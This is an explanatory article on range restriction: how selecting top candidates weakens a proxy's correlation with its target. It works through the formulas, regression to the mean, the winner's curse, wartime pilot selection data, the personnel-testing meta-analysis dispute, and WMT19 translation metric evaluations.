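# Range restriction: why a proxy score that works overall can fail to rank the best candidates

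## What happens to a correlation when only the top scorers are kept

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation that occurs when an earlier selection has narrowed the spread of the candidates it is computed on. It matters wherever people choose by a proxy, a score that is easier to obtain than the target, which is the quality they care about. People usually measure the target by human judgement or by a real outcome. For example, an admissions test is a proxy for later grades, and an automatic translation metric, a program that scores a translation in a fraction of a second, is a proxy for a bilingual reader's opinion. Developers normally validate a proxy by correlating it with the target over candidates of every quality, including very bad ones. They then use it to choose among the best few, where the correlation is often much weaker.

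Suppose a metric correlates at 0.9 with human judgement across a thousand candidate translations. A team keeps the hundred with the highest metric scores and wants to use the same metric to rank them. Among those hundred, the correlation will be about 0.65, even if the metric is exactly as accurate on good translations as on bad ones.

The correlation here is Pearson's r, the covariance of two variables (how far they move together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 whatever the units, and it measures only the straight-line part of a relation. Evaluators of automatic metrics often report Kendall's tau instead, which depends only on order. Tau is the share of candidate pairs that the proxy and target put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is lower than r on the same data, which *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between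 correlation measures, attributes to a difference of scale. With bell-shaped data, an r of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of about 0.71, so the proxy and target agree on the order of roughly 86 pairs in every 100. Among the top hundred candidates, they agree on about 71 pairs in every 100, and tau is 0.41.

### The arithmetic of the drop

If proxy and target are jointly normal and each is measured in standard deviations from its own average, a candidate's target value is its proxy score times the correlation r, plus a residual. The residual is the part of the candidate's quality that the proxy misses. It is unrelated to the proxy score, so its standard deviation is the same for high and low scorers. That standard deviation is √(1 − r²), or 0.44 when r is 0.9.

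When only the top tenth by proxy score are kept, their scores lie closer together than those in the full pool. The spread ratio, u, measures how much closer. It is the standard deviation of proxy scores in the selected group divided by their standard deviation in the full pool, and for the top tenth of a bell curve it is about 0.41. The part of the target that the proxy accounts for shrinks in the same proportion, from a spread of 0.9 to 0.37. The residuals, which are the part the proxy misses, keep their spread of 0.44 because nobody selected on them. So the part the proxy accounts for has about twice the spread of the residuals in the full pool, but less spread than the residuals in the top tenth.

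That is the whole mechanism. Writing r′ for the correlation in the selected group,

$$\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}} = u\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Each side of the equation is a ratio of explained to unexplained spread, and selection multiplies that ratio by u. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the same relation solved for r′, as ur/√(1 + (u² − 1)r²), and trace this branch of statistics to Karl Pearson's work of 1903. Psychologists mostly use the equation in reverse, to correct a restricted correlation upwards. Hunter, Schmidt and Le also point out that the percentage reduction differs between proxies because r is in the denominator. When only the top tenth are kept, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 72% of its original size and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 46%.

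| Candidates kept, by proxy score | u | r′ if r = 0.9 | r′ if r = 0.7 | r′ if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Much of the drop in correlation comes from the first cuts to the pool. Removing the lower-scoring half lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.33, while the much harsher cut from the top tenth to the top hundredth lowers it by only 0.05. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out slowly enough that even the top hundredth keeps almost a third of the original spread in scores.

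Real data show much the same pattern. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, uses scores from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66 in the full group. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, a cutoff an elite college might use, u is 0.51 and the correlation is 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41.

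If a researcher instead keeps the two ends of the pool and drops the middle, u rises above 1 and the correlation goes up. *Direct Selection* gives the example of dropping everyone within half a standard deviation of the average, which makes u about 1.26. By the formula, that would raise a correlation of 0.7 to 0.78. So a validation set stocked with very good and very bad candidates can make a proxy look better than it is, for the same reason that a shortlist makes it look poor.

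### Why a lower correlation need not mean a worse proxy

Selecting on the proxy changes neither the regression slope nor the residual spread. On average, judges still rate a candidate 0.9 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation it gains on the metric (in units of the full pool). The residual spread is still 0.44, so errors in predicting a translation's quality from its score are typically as large in the top tenth as anywhere else. Only the differences between candidates have become smaller, so the same errors disrupt their ranking more. Similarly, a bathroom scale that errs by a kilogram or so is good enough to sort a random crowd by weight, but the same scale is nearly useless for sorting a crew of lightweight rowers, whose weights are close together.

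A fall from 0.9 to 0.65 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the metric works less well at the top, because an unchanged metric would produce the same fall. Some of the residual may also come from errors by the human judges rather than the metric, and a fixed amount of noise in their ratings matters more as the candidates get closer together.

The lower correlation still matters, even though the formula can correct for restriction of range. *Predictive validities* (2009) makes this point about the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to American graduate schools. Researchers for the test's publishers had raised some of its correlations with later success to allow for the restriction, for instance from 0.24 to 0.38, reasoning that the restricted figures make the test look worse than it is. *Predictive validities* replies that the raised figures make it look better than it is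 for the decisions people use it to make. This goes a little too far for admissions, because applicants vary more than the students who got in, but it seems right for a choice among candidates who have all passed the cut. A team hoping that the metric will find the best of the final hundred translations should therefore use the 0.65, although the 0.9 is the relevant figure when deciding whether to screen the full thousand with it.

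*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) shows that narrowing the range of measured characteristics at entry does not narrow the range of outcomes nearly as much. In its simulation, students with near-identical records go on to perform very differently, and the correlation is weakest in the lower half of the admitted group, where the records are most alike. The normal model gives the same result. With r at 0.5, the top tenth by proxy score keeps 41% of the original spread on the proxy and 89% on the target. The finalists still differ widely in quality, but the proxy is no longer much help in ranking them.

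### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

The correlation r among all candidates also affects how good the finalists are as a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth by proxy score average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. On the target they average r times that, or 1.58 if r is 0.9, 1.23 if r is 0.7, and 0.88 if r is 0.5. This shortfall is called regression to the mean. It occurs because a very high proxy score usually reflects both quality and luck, and the luck does not carry over to the target.

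Francis Galton gave the first full statement of regression toward the mean in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale. He averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" and found that children deviated from the population average of 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as their mid-parent did. Parents three inches above average had children about two inches above average, and short parents had children who were less short than themselves. Galton explained this by heredity. He thought children inherit partly from remote ancestors, whose average is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution.

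But the table of heights also works backwards. Galton noticed that if one starts from the children, the typical mid-parent of an exceptional man deviates only one-third as much as the man does. Ancestral dilution cannot account for that, since parents inherit nothing from their sons. Galton's own reason for it was a matter of counting. Ordinary parents are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often their lucky son than the average son of exceptional parents. Any imperfect correlation produces the same pattern, heredity or no heredity. (The fractions differ because an average of two parents varies less than a single person. In units of each group's own spread, both come to about 0.47, which is the correlation.)

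When a single candidate is chosen for scoring highest, its score tends to overstate its true quality. This is called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Their 1971 article was also the first to use the phrase, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. They studied auctions of drilling rights, in which several firms estimate the oil under the same tract. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high and some too low. The firms with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner tends to be a firm that guessed too high. A company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Its estimates can be correct on average across all the tracts it bid for, yet too high on average for those it won.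 The curse worsens as the number of rival bidders grows. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) built a formal model to examine this hypothesis and found that it held much more generally than for oil leases.

Thaler describes two versions of the winner's curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. The milder version is the relevant one for proxy scores, since nobody pays a price. A simple example comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in the article *Optimizer's curse*. Three options each have a true value of zero. Someone estimates their values with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, all of which is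 error.

People readily fall for the harsher version in the classroom. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. One study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A reanalysis with different assumptions about oil prices and interest found profits, but it also found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have done better by scaling down all their bids. Anyone who knows about the curse can do this, which helps show how the three ideas differ.

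Suppose the team using the translation metric, with its scores in standard deviations, takes a score of 2 to mean that a translation is 2 standard deviations better than average. The translation with the highest score will then, on average, be worse than they expect. Multiplying every score by 0.9 removes this winner's curse, because each score then equals the average quality of the translations that receive it. But this does not change the order of the translations, so the correlation among the top hundred is still 0.65, and the metric will pick the same translation as before, with the same chance of missing a better one. Smith and Winkler's example is the reverse case, where the overstatement is as large as it could be and there is no correlation to lose, because the options do not differ.

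Regression to the mean occurs in groups picked from the bottom as well as from the top. It also occurs when the proxy and target have no units in common, such as a test score and a salary, where it is unclear what it would mean for the score to "overstate" the target. Regression to the mean is not a reason to avoid selecting. A group that averages 1.58 standard deviations above the mean on the target is excellent, even if someone hoped for 1.75 based on its members' scores.

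### When the target, or a mix, defines the top

Researchers studying "the best systems" often mean the ones that human judges rated best, so they are selecting on the target. For jointly normal variables, the correlation falls by the same formula, with u now computed on the target. The correlation within the top tenth by human judgement is again 0.65.

When only the judges' favourites are kept, the slope of proxy on target and the scatter around that line stay the same, but the slope of target on proxy changes. In the running example it drops from 0.9 to about 0.47, and the scatter of quality around the line drops from 0.44 to 0.31. Someone who plotted quality against metric score for this group would see a line about half as steep as before and might conclude that the relationship flattens at the top, when the selection alone had flattened it. Regression to the mean also reverses direction.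 The judges' top tenth average 1.75 on the target and 1.58 on the proxy, so the metric's scores seem too low for the best work, which is the same effect that appears when Galton's table is read from the children's side.

Human ratings also contain error, so selecting on them partly selects for that error. A system can reach the judges' top tenth by being good or by getting lucky ratings, and a weaker system needs more luck to get there. As a result, true value and measurement error correlate negatively in a group selected on a measured score, even if they were unrelated in the full pool. Hunter and colleagues describe this effect and give a worked example in which the correlation is −0.47.

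A correlation falls most when people select on the proxy and target together. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated a thousand cases with two scores, A and B, that correlated at 0.50, and kept half of the cases under several rules. Keeping the top half on A left a correlation of 0.33, in line with the formula. Keeping the top half on the sum of A and B left 0.05. When they started with two uncorrelated scores, selecting on the sum produced a correlation of −0.47. Selecting on the sum removes candidates who are low on both scores, who had raised the correlation, and keeps those low on A only if they are very high on B.

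After a stricter cut, a useful proxy can correlate negatively with the target. If the finalists are the top tenth on an equal mix of proxy and target, a correlation of 0.9 in the full pool becomes 0.53, 0.7 becomes roughly zero, and 0.5 becomes −0.33. Equal weights are the worst case. Sackett and colleagues got a correlation of 0.13 when A counted three times as much as B, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. Separate cuts on A and then B, which prevented a high mark on one from making up for a low mark on the other, left a correlation of 0.35. They also found the effect in real admissions data from Belgian medical and dental schools, where a science test and a test of general mental ability correlated at only 0.13 among the 30% or so who had passed. Correcting for the way the schools had combined the tests raised the correlation to 0.46.

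Sackett and colleagues note that in personnel work, a mix of this kind can combine two predictors but never a predictor and the outcome, because the employer has not seen the outcome when choosing. With automatic metrics, the mix can include the outcome. A team deciding which of its translation systems to enter in a competition may well look at the metric and also read some of the output, so the entrants are already selected on both.

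Selection on some third variable is more common than any of these pure cases. Le and Schmidt (2006) call selection purely on the score itself rare in employment and education, since people are hired on interviews, references and hunches. Selection on a third variable usually lowers the correlation less. In the setup of Sackett and colleagues, keeping the top half on a third score that correlated at 0.50 with each of the other two lowered the correlation between those two only to 0.42. Whether the slope stays the same depends on how the third variable relates to the target. According to *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer with examples from astronomy, the slope doesn't change if the third variable is connected to the target only through the proxy, because the selection then amounts to a noisy selection on the proxy. If the third variable and the target remain correlated among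 candidates with equal proxy scores, the selection biases the data.

### Three causes of a drop

When a proxy's correlation is lower among the best candidates, the cause may be a narrower spread of scores, a small number of candidates, or a real change in the relationship at the top. These causes can act together, and each needs a different response.

The effect worked through above comes from narrower spread and does not require a fault in the proxy. Given r, u and how the candidates were selected, we can predict r′ before measuring it. If a top-N correlation (the correlation computed on only the best N candidates) matches that prediction, it needs no further explanation.

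Keeping only the top scorers leaves few candidates, so the correlation among them is noisy. If the true correlation in the top group is 0.65, samples of ten will give values between about 0.03 and 0.91 95% of the time. A published figure of 0.2 from ten systems is therefore compatible with a metric that works as it should. So is 0.9, though an evaluator would probably not question that result. The narrower spread of scores also weakens the correlation, and weaker correlations take more data to detect. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from zero needs about 29 candidates. In the top tenth, where 0.5 has become 0.23, the same chance requires about 145 candidates, and so a starting pool of about 1,450. Industrial psychologists met this problem when planning validation studies, and *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction*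 reports that selection on a third variable usually requires substantially smaller samples than selection on the test itself.

A real change at the top means that the relation between proxy and target is different there. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, list the conditions under which the standard correction recovers the full-pool correlation: the target must rise with the proxy in a straight line, the scatter around the line must be even, and selection must depend on the proxy alone. The relation would change if either of the first two conditions failed at the top. The line could bend, for example because a metric gives full marks to any competent translation and so cannot score an excellent one higher. Or the scatter could widen, if the best candidates differ in ways that the metric does not measure.

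A shallower slope or wider scatter among the top tenth would push the correlation there below the expected 0.65. Halving the slope would lower it to 0.39, and increasing the scatter by half would lower it to 0.49. But selecting candidates on a mix of the metric and human judgement gives 0.53 even when nothing is wrong with the metric, and with only ten candidates, any of these figures could arise by chance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the slope, the scatter, the number of candidates and some account of how the finalists were chosen, but published evaluations often report only the correlation.

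## Wartime pilot selection and the correction for restricted range

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces sent more than a thousand men to flight school regardless of their test scores. Normally, applicants took a qualifying examination, and those who passed took about twenty more tests, some on paper and some on apparatus that measured things like reaction time and finger dexterity. Psychologists combined the results into a pilot "stanine" (short for "standard nine"), a score from 1 to 9 in steps of half a standard deviation. The stanine was a proxy for success in flight school, and by the end of the war a man needed at least a 7 to get in.

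For the experiment, recruiters accepted any volunteer who passed the physical examination and had no criminal record. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, reports that 42% of these recruits had failed the qualifying examination. The psychologists left the stanines off the recruits' service records and mixed the men in with ordinary trainees, so instructors could not tell whom the Air Forces would usually have turned away. Of the 1,311 recruits, 159 never started pilot training, and about a fifth of the total graduated as pilots.

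Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, compared the validity of the tests, meaning their correlation with passing or failing, among 1,036 men from the experiment and among the 136 of them who had both passed the examination and reached the stanine the Air Forces required at the end of the war.

| Score | All 1,036 men | The 136 qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
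| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Among the 136 qualified men, the stanine's correlation with success was less than a third of its value in the full group, and the ranking of the tests also changed. Mechanical Principles predicted success much better than Arithmetic Reasoning in the full group. Among the qualified men, it looked worthless, while Arithmetic Reasoning looked as good as the whole stanine. A psychologist with data on only these men might have thrown out some of the best tests. Correlations fell by about 0.30 on average for the tests that counted towards the pilot stanine, and by about 0.15 for the others. Selection on the stanine had narrowed the spread of scores most on the tests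 that made it up. It had also made those scores offset one another, because a man with a low score on one test needed higher scores on others to qualify.

Experiments like this are rare because they are expensive. Most of these men failed, and each took up a training place in wartime. But without training them, nobody could have known how candidates who would normally be rejected would do. Thorndike, who also wrote the chapter on the experiment in DuBois's volume, gave three reasons for running it when a correction formula already existed. Real outcomes persuade laymen better than calculations do, a statistician ought to check the assumptions behind the calculations, and nobody had fully worked out how to correct for several selections in a row or for a pass-or-fail outcome. In the experiment, none of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 with a 2 or 3 did. Of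 98 men with an 8 or 9 (counting a bonus for flying experience), only 15 dropped out through poor flying, fear or their own request.

### Correcting the pilot figures

The correction for restricted range is the formula for the drop, run backwards. Selection multiplies the ratio r/√(1 − r²) by the spread ratio u, so multiplying the restricted ratio by U = 1/u restores it:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = U\,\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}}$$

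Squaring both sides and solving for r gives

$$r = \frac{U r'}{\sqrt{1+(U^2-1)\,r'^2}}$$

Psychologists call this Thorndike's Case II, after the numbering that his 1949 textbook made popular, though Pearson had derived it first.

DuBois's volume gives enough detail to estimate u for the pilots. Among all the men who took the tests, the pilot stanine had a standard deviation of 2.04. There were 118 men at stanine 7, 44 at stanine 8 and 22 at stanine 9, and the standard deviation among these is 0.70. That makes u about 0.34 and U about 2.9. (The match is not exact, because a few of these men had failed the examination or never began training.)

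With this u, the formula predicts that the correlation of 0.64 in the full group will fall to 0.27 among the qualified men. The observed correlation was 0.18. The narrower spread therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the fall, and chance could easily produce the remaining gap of 0.09. In a sample of 136, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about 0.01 to 0.34, and that interval is even wider when the outcome is only pass or fail.

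Correcting 0.18 upwards, however, gives 0.47, well short of the 0.64 found in the experiment. The correction also magnifies the noise, turning the range of 0.01 to 0.34 into one of 0.04 to 0.72. Someone with data on only the 136 qualified men could have learned from the formula that the stanine probably predicted better than it seemed to, but not how much better.

The pass/fail outcome causes a separate problem. Thorndike used biserial correlations, which assume that a cutoff on a bell curve of ability separates pass from fail, and estimate the correlation with that ability. If ability follows a bell curve among all applicants, it can't also follow one among those selected for high scores. When Thorndike's colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, the corrected correlation was always too low. The error reached 20% when selection removed 60% of the candidates and 90% of the full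 pool would have passed.

Thorndike also suspected that scores really were less closely related to outcomes among the top candidates. Instructors may find it harder to tell good trainees apart than to spot bad ones. He also thought that as classes became abler and schools still had to fail a standard share of them, reasons other than flying skill increasingly decided who failed. An officer followed up the 15 men with stanines of 8 or 9 who had failed, and reported some lack of motivation in about half of them and poor or unsympathetic instruction in perhaps a third. This is weak evidence, since the officer knew the outcomes and the men may have been making excuses. The correlation could have dropped without any such change, although 136 men are too few to rule one out.

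Larger samples of ordinary trainees gave steadier results. Thorndike compared the correction with a method that fits a line to the pass rates at each stanine instead of using the restricted correlation. Over 20 classes, of about 137,000 men in total, the median correlation was 0.41 before correction, 0.52 after it and 0.50 by the other method. This agreement is only limited support for the correction, because both methods extend the same straight line to men who never trained. The most comparable figure from the experiment, for men who had passed the qualifying examination, was 0.59, though it also covers the preflight course.

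### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the slope and scatter found among the selected candidates also hold for everyone else. Pearson's derivation relied on normal distributions, but Thorndike describes a later one that needs only the straight line and even scatter listed by Gross and Fleischman. If the line is flatter at the top than lower down, the corrected figure will be too low. In the extreme case, a score that separates bad candidates from good ones but cannot rank the good ones has a restricted correlation of zero, and the correction leaves it at zero. Wider scatter at the top has a similar effect. Researchers cannot detect either problem from the selected group's data, which leave out the candidates needed for comparison.

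The formula also assumes that selection was on the score being corrected. Thorndike had picked out the qualified men mainly by their stanine, of which the Complex Coordination test was only one part. The test's correlation among these men was −0.03. Since the formula never changes the sign of a correlation, no value of U could bring it back to 0.40.

For selection on a third variable, Thorndike gives another of Pearson's formulas, now known as Case III. If x is the proxy, y the target and z the variable that decided who got in, the correlation in the full pool is

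$$R_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + r_{xz}\,r_{yz}\,(U^2-1)}{\sqrt{\left[1+r_{xz}^2(U^2-1)\right]\left[1+r_{yz}^2(U^2-1)\right]}}$$

The correlations on the right come from the selected group, and U is the ratio of spreads for z rather than for x. Because of the added term in the numerator, a correlation that is near zero or negative in the selected group can be clearly positive after correction.

The experiment offers a milder test of this formula. The 58% of men who passed the qualifying examination were selected on that examination alone. It correlated at 0.66 with the stanine and at about 0.50 with success. Run forwards, with u in place of U, the formula predicts that the stanine's validity will fall from 0.64 to 0.56. DuBois's volume gives 0.59. The match is good, but the calculation required knowing what the selection variable was and how it related to the other variables.

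### The dispute over overcorrection

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much to correct when these details are missing. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that the usual correction was too small because it used the formula for selection on the test itself, even though employers had chosen the workers in other ways. They estimated that earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

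Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the opposite complaint in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. The two are compatible, since the earlier complaint was about the choice of formula and this one was about the value of U used in it.

Meta-analysts seldom know U for every study they pool, so they take it from the few that report it and apply it to all of them. According to Sackett and colleagues, those few are not typical. A study can normally report U only if it tested applicants and followed up those who were hired, in which case the employer may well have used the test to choose them. Many other studies, called concurrent studies, test people already in the job, who were almost certainly hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Selection by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores correlate,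 and Sackett and colleagues found no correlations much above 0.50 between different kinds of selection method.

If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of test scores falls to 0.60 of what it was, so U is 1.67. If the employer hires the top half on an interview that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the spread falls only to about 0.92, and U is 1.09. Under Case II, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.46 with the larger U and 0.32 with the smaller one. Using the larger U for both kinds of study therefore inflates the average corrected correlation. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of many selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews replaced tests of mental ability at the top of the ranking.

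Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied with *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, which challenged the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023) called that recommendation "sensational" and pointed out that most of the revised estimates were in effect the uncorrected ones. Sackett and colleagues answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They objected to correcting in meta-analyses, where the original studies often do not report how the employees were hired.

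The remaining, narrower disagreement is about what to do when U is unknown. Making no correction is the same as setting U at 1, which is too low if the earlier selection narrowed the range at all. Sackett and colleagues accept in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023) that a correlation from a restricted sample is an underestimate. Employees may also have passed through several filters, from deciding to apply to keeping the job. But a U borrowed from studies with a different kind of selection can be much too high. It seems more honest to report the uncorrected figure as a probable minimum, alongside a range of corrected ones, than to present either as the answer.

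Newer data suggest that restricted range explains only part of the difference between older and newer estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings and, in the studies that had followed up applicants, for restricted range. Psychologists had long cited a figure of 0.51 from a 1998 review. For restricted range alone to explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.51, U would have to be about 2.6, as if employers had hired fewer than the top tenth of applicants on the test itself. Ordinary jobs are not that selective on average, so something else must differ between the older and newer studies.

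Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, traced some of the overcorrection to the choice of comparison group. Researchers had often measured the unrestricted spread from national norms instead of from recent applicants to the same employer. People apply for jobs they think they can get, so applicants tend to be more alike than the nation as a whole. Using national norms therefore makes U too large. Thorndike had a similar problem. The textbook standard deviation of the stanine was often larger than the standard deviation in the groups tested from month to month, and he suggested this might be why some of his corrected figures were too high.

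Critics of the 2022 revision have not conceded. Cucina and Hayes argued in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that a low validity for mental ability leads to several paradoxes. In September 2025, they joined Oh and other critics to write *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues), which defends the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions.

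## Translation metrics and the strongest systems of 2019

The Army Air Forces had to send unqualified men to flight school to learn how well the stanine worked over the full range of candidates. Evaluators of translation metrics get the full range with almost no extra work, because people rate every system that enters a translation contest. They can then drop the weak systems one by one and see how the metric's correlation with the human ratings changes.

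The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest for translation systems and another for the metrics that score them. In 2019, 13 research groups entered 24 metrics, and the organisers tested them on 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reported that most metrics agreed closely with human judgement across all the systems in a language pair, but that in several pairs the agreement disappeared when only the best few systems were compared. The paper concluded that BLEU, the most widely used metric, was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. Other researchers soon disputed what this loss of agreement meant.

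### How WMT validates a metric

The human scores come from a method called Direct Assessment. A rater reads a translation next to either the source text or a reference (a professional translation) and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the translation conveys the meaning. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organisers convert each person's ratings into standard deviations from that person's average, then average the converted ratings for each system. English–German systems received about 2,150 ratings each, mostly from translation researchers who saw the source text and not the reference.

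A metric also gives each system a single score for its translation of the whole test set of about 2,000 sentences. The organisers compute Pearson's r between the metric scores and the human scores. In their conference slides, Ma and colleagues gave an example with five systems whose human scores fell from 0.594 to −0.246. The systems' BLEU scores fell in the same order, from 0.269 to 0.164, and the correlation was 0.995.

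Each data point in this system-level comparison is a whole system rather than a sentence. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the noise in individual scores, which is one reason system-level correlations are so high. It also leaves few data points. Most language pairs in 2019 had between 10 and 16 systems, and English–German had the most, with 22.

The metrics in the dispute work in quite different ways:

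- BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and short runs of words also occur in the reference, and penalises translations that are too short. Researchers usually multiply it by 100 and talk of BLEU points.
- TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference.
- chrF resembles BLEU but matches runs of characters, so a different ending on the right word costs less.
- YiSi-1 compares the meanings of phrases, using numerical representations of words in context from the language model BERT. A good synonym can therefore earn credit.
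- ESIM is a neural network that also starts from BERT's representations, and its developers trained it on human ratings from the previous year's contest.
- YiSi-2 works like YiSi-1 but compares the translation with the source text, and needs no reference.

### The fall among the top English–German systems

BLEU had a correlation of 0.969 with the human scores across all 22 English–German systems. Ma and colleagues then ranked the systems by human score and recomputed the correlation for only the top N, reducing N from 22 to 4. The correlation fell below 0.5 for the top ten and was negative for the top six and the top four.

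They had selected the systems on the target, so the formula for range restriction applies with the spread ratio u computed on the human scores. For the correlation to fall from 0.969 to 0.5, u would have to be about 0.15. A ratio that low is plausible because one system accounts for most of the spread in the full field, and the first cut removes it. In the scatter plot in Ma and colleagues, that system has a human score of −1.77, while the other 21 lie between −0.40 and 0.35. If the scores had followed a bell curve, u would have been well above 0.15, because even the top tenth of a bell curve keeps 0.41 of the original spread, and these ten systems were nearly half the field.

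The published human scores allow a direct calculation of u, and so of the correlation that an unchanged metric would produce.

| Systems kept | Standard deviation of human scores | u | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.43 | 1 | – | 0.97 |
| Top 10 | 0.085 | 0.20 | 0.61 | below 0.5 |
| Top 6 | 0.061 | 0.14 | 0.48 | negative |
| Top 4 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.46 | negative |

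The narrower spread explains most of the fall for the top ten. It cannot explain the negative values, because the formula never changes a correlation's sign. Either chance or a real change in how BLEU behaves among good systems must also have contributed.

Chance could easily have produced these results. Even if the predictions in the table were exactly right, random scatter would make the correlation negative about one time in five for the top four systems and one time in nine for the top six. The two results also aren't independent, because the top six include the top four. And Ma and colleagues chose English–German as a sample plot from 18 language pairs, so it may be more striking than most.

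The wider evidence was mixed. BLEU and the other simple metrics clearly declined in seven of the 18 language pairs: German–English, German–French, English–German, English–Kazakh, Lithuanian–English, Russian–English and Chinese–English. Most of the newer metrics declined in the same pairs, though BERTr, another metric based on BERT, declined less. A few metrics that used no reference did better among the top systems than over the whole field.

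English–Czech was one of the pairs without a strong decline, because its human scores were spread fairly evenly from −0.65 to 0.40, with no system far behind the rest. The top six systems kept 54% of the original spread, compared with 14% for the top six in English–German. BLEU's correlation over all the English–Czech systems was 0.994, and the formula predicts 0.98 for the top six, a fall too small to notice on a plot.

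The English–Chinese result is harder to explain by range restriction, because the correlations rose as the weaker systems were removed, even though the spread of human scores narrowed. Either the rise was due to chance, or the metrics had given some of the weaker systems inaccurate scores, and removing those systems removed the errors.

### Windows of fixed size

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, objected that lowering N in a top-N plot both raises the average quality of the remaining systems and leaves fewer of them. To separate the two effects, they used a fixed window of four or eight systems and moved it up the ranking from worst to best. If metrics were less reliable for strong systems, the correlation should have fallen as the window approached the top.

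The correlation showed no consistent trend. It fluctuated at every level of quality, and more in groups of four systems than in groups of eight. In German–English, BLEU and chrF each had a correlation of 1 with the human scores over the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 over the top four. Those two groups have three systems in common, so replacing a single system reversed the correlation.

Fisher's transformation shows how little a correlation from four systems can establish. Correlations have lopsided sampling errors because they cannot go above 1, and the transformation stretches the scale to make the errors roughly bell-shaped:

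$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With r = 0.9 and n = 4, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.49 to 3.43, and converting back gives correlations from about −0.45 to 0.998. An observed correlation of 0.9 among four systems is thus compatible with a metric that ranks them nearly perfectly and with one that tends to rank them backwards. With eight systems the interval is 0.53 to 0.98, and with 22 it is 0.77 to 0.96. (The method assumes bell-shaped data and is rough for samples this small, but a better method would not rescue the top four.)

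The human scores are also imprecise. The four best German–English systems scored between 0.121 and 0.146. Each of these averages rests on about 2,300 ratings and is uncertain by roughly 0.02, so the whole gap between first and fourth place could be noise. Even a metric that measured the true quality of all four systems perfectly might have disagreed with the official order. Mathur and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the human scores in a group do not differ significantly, any correlation within the group could be due to chance.

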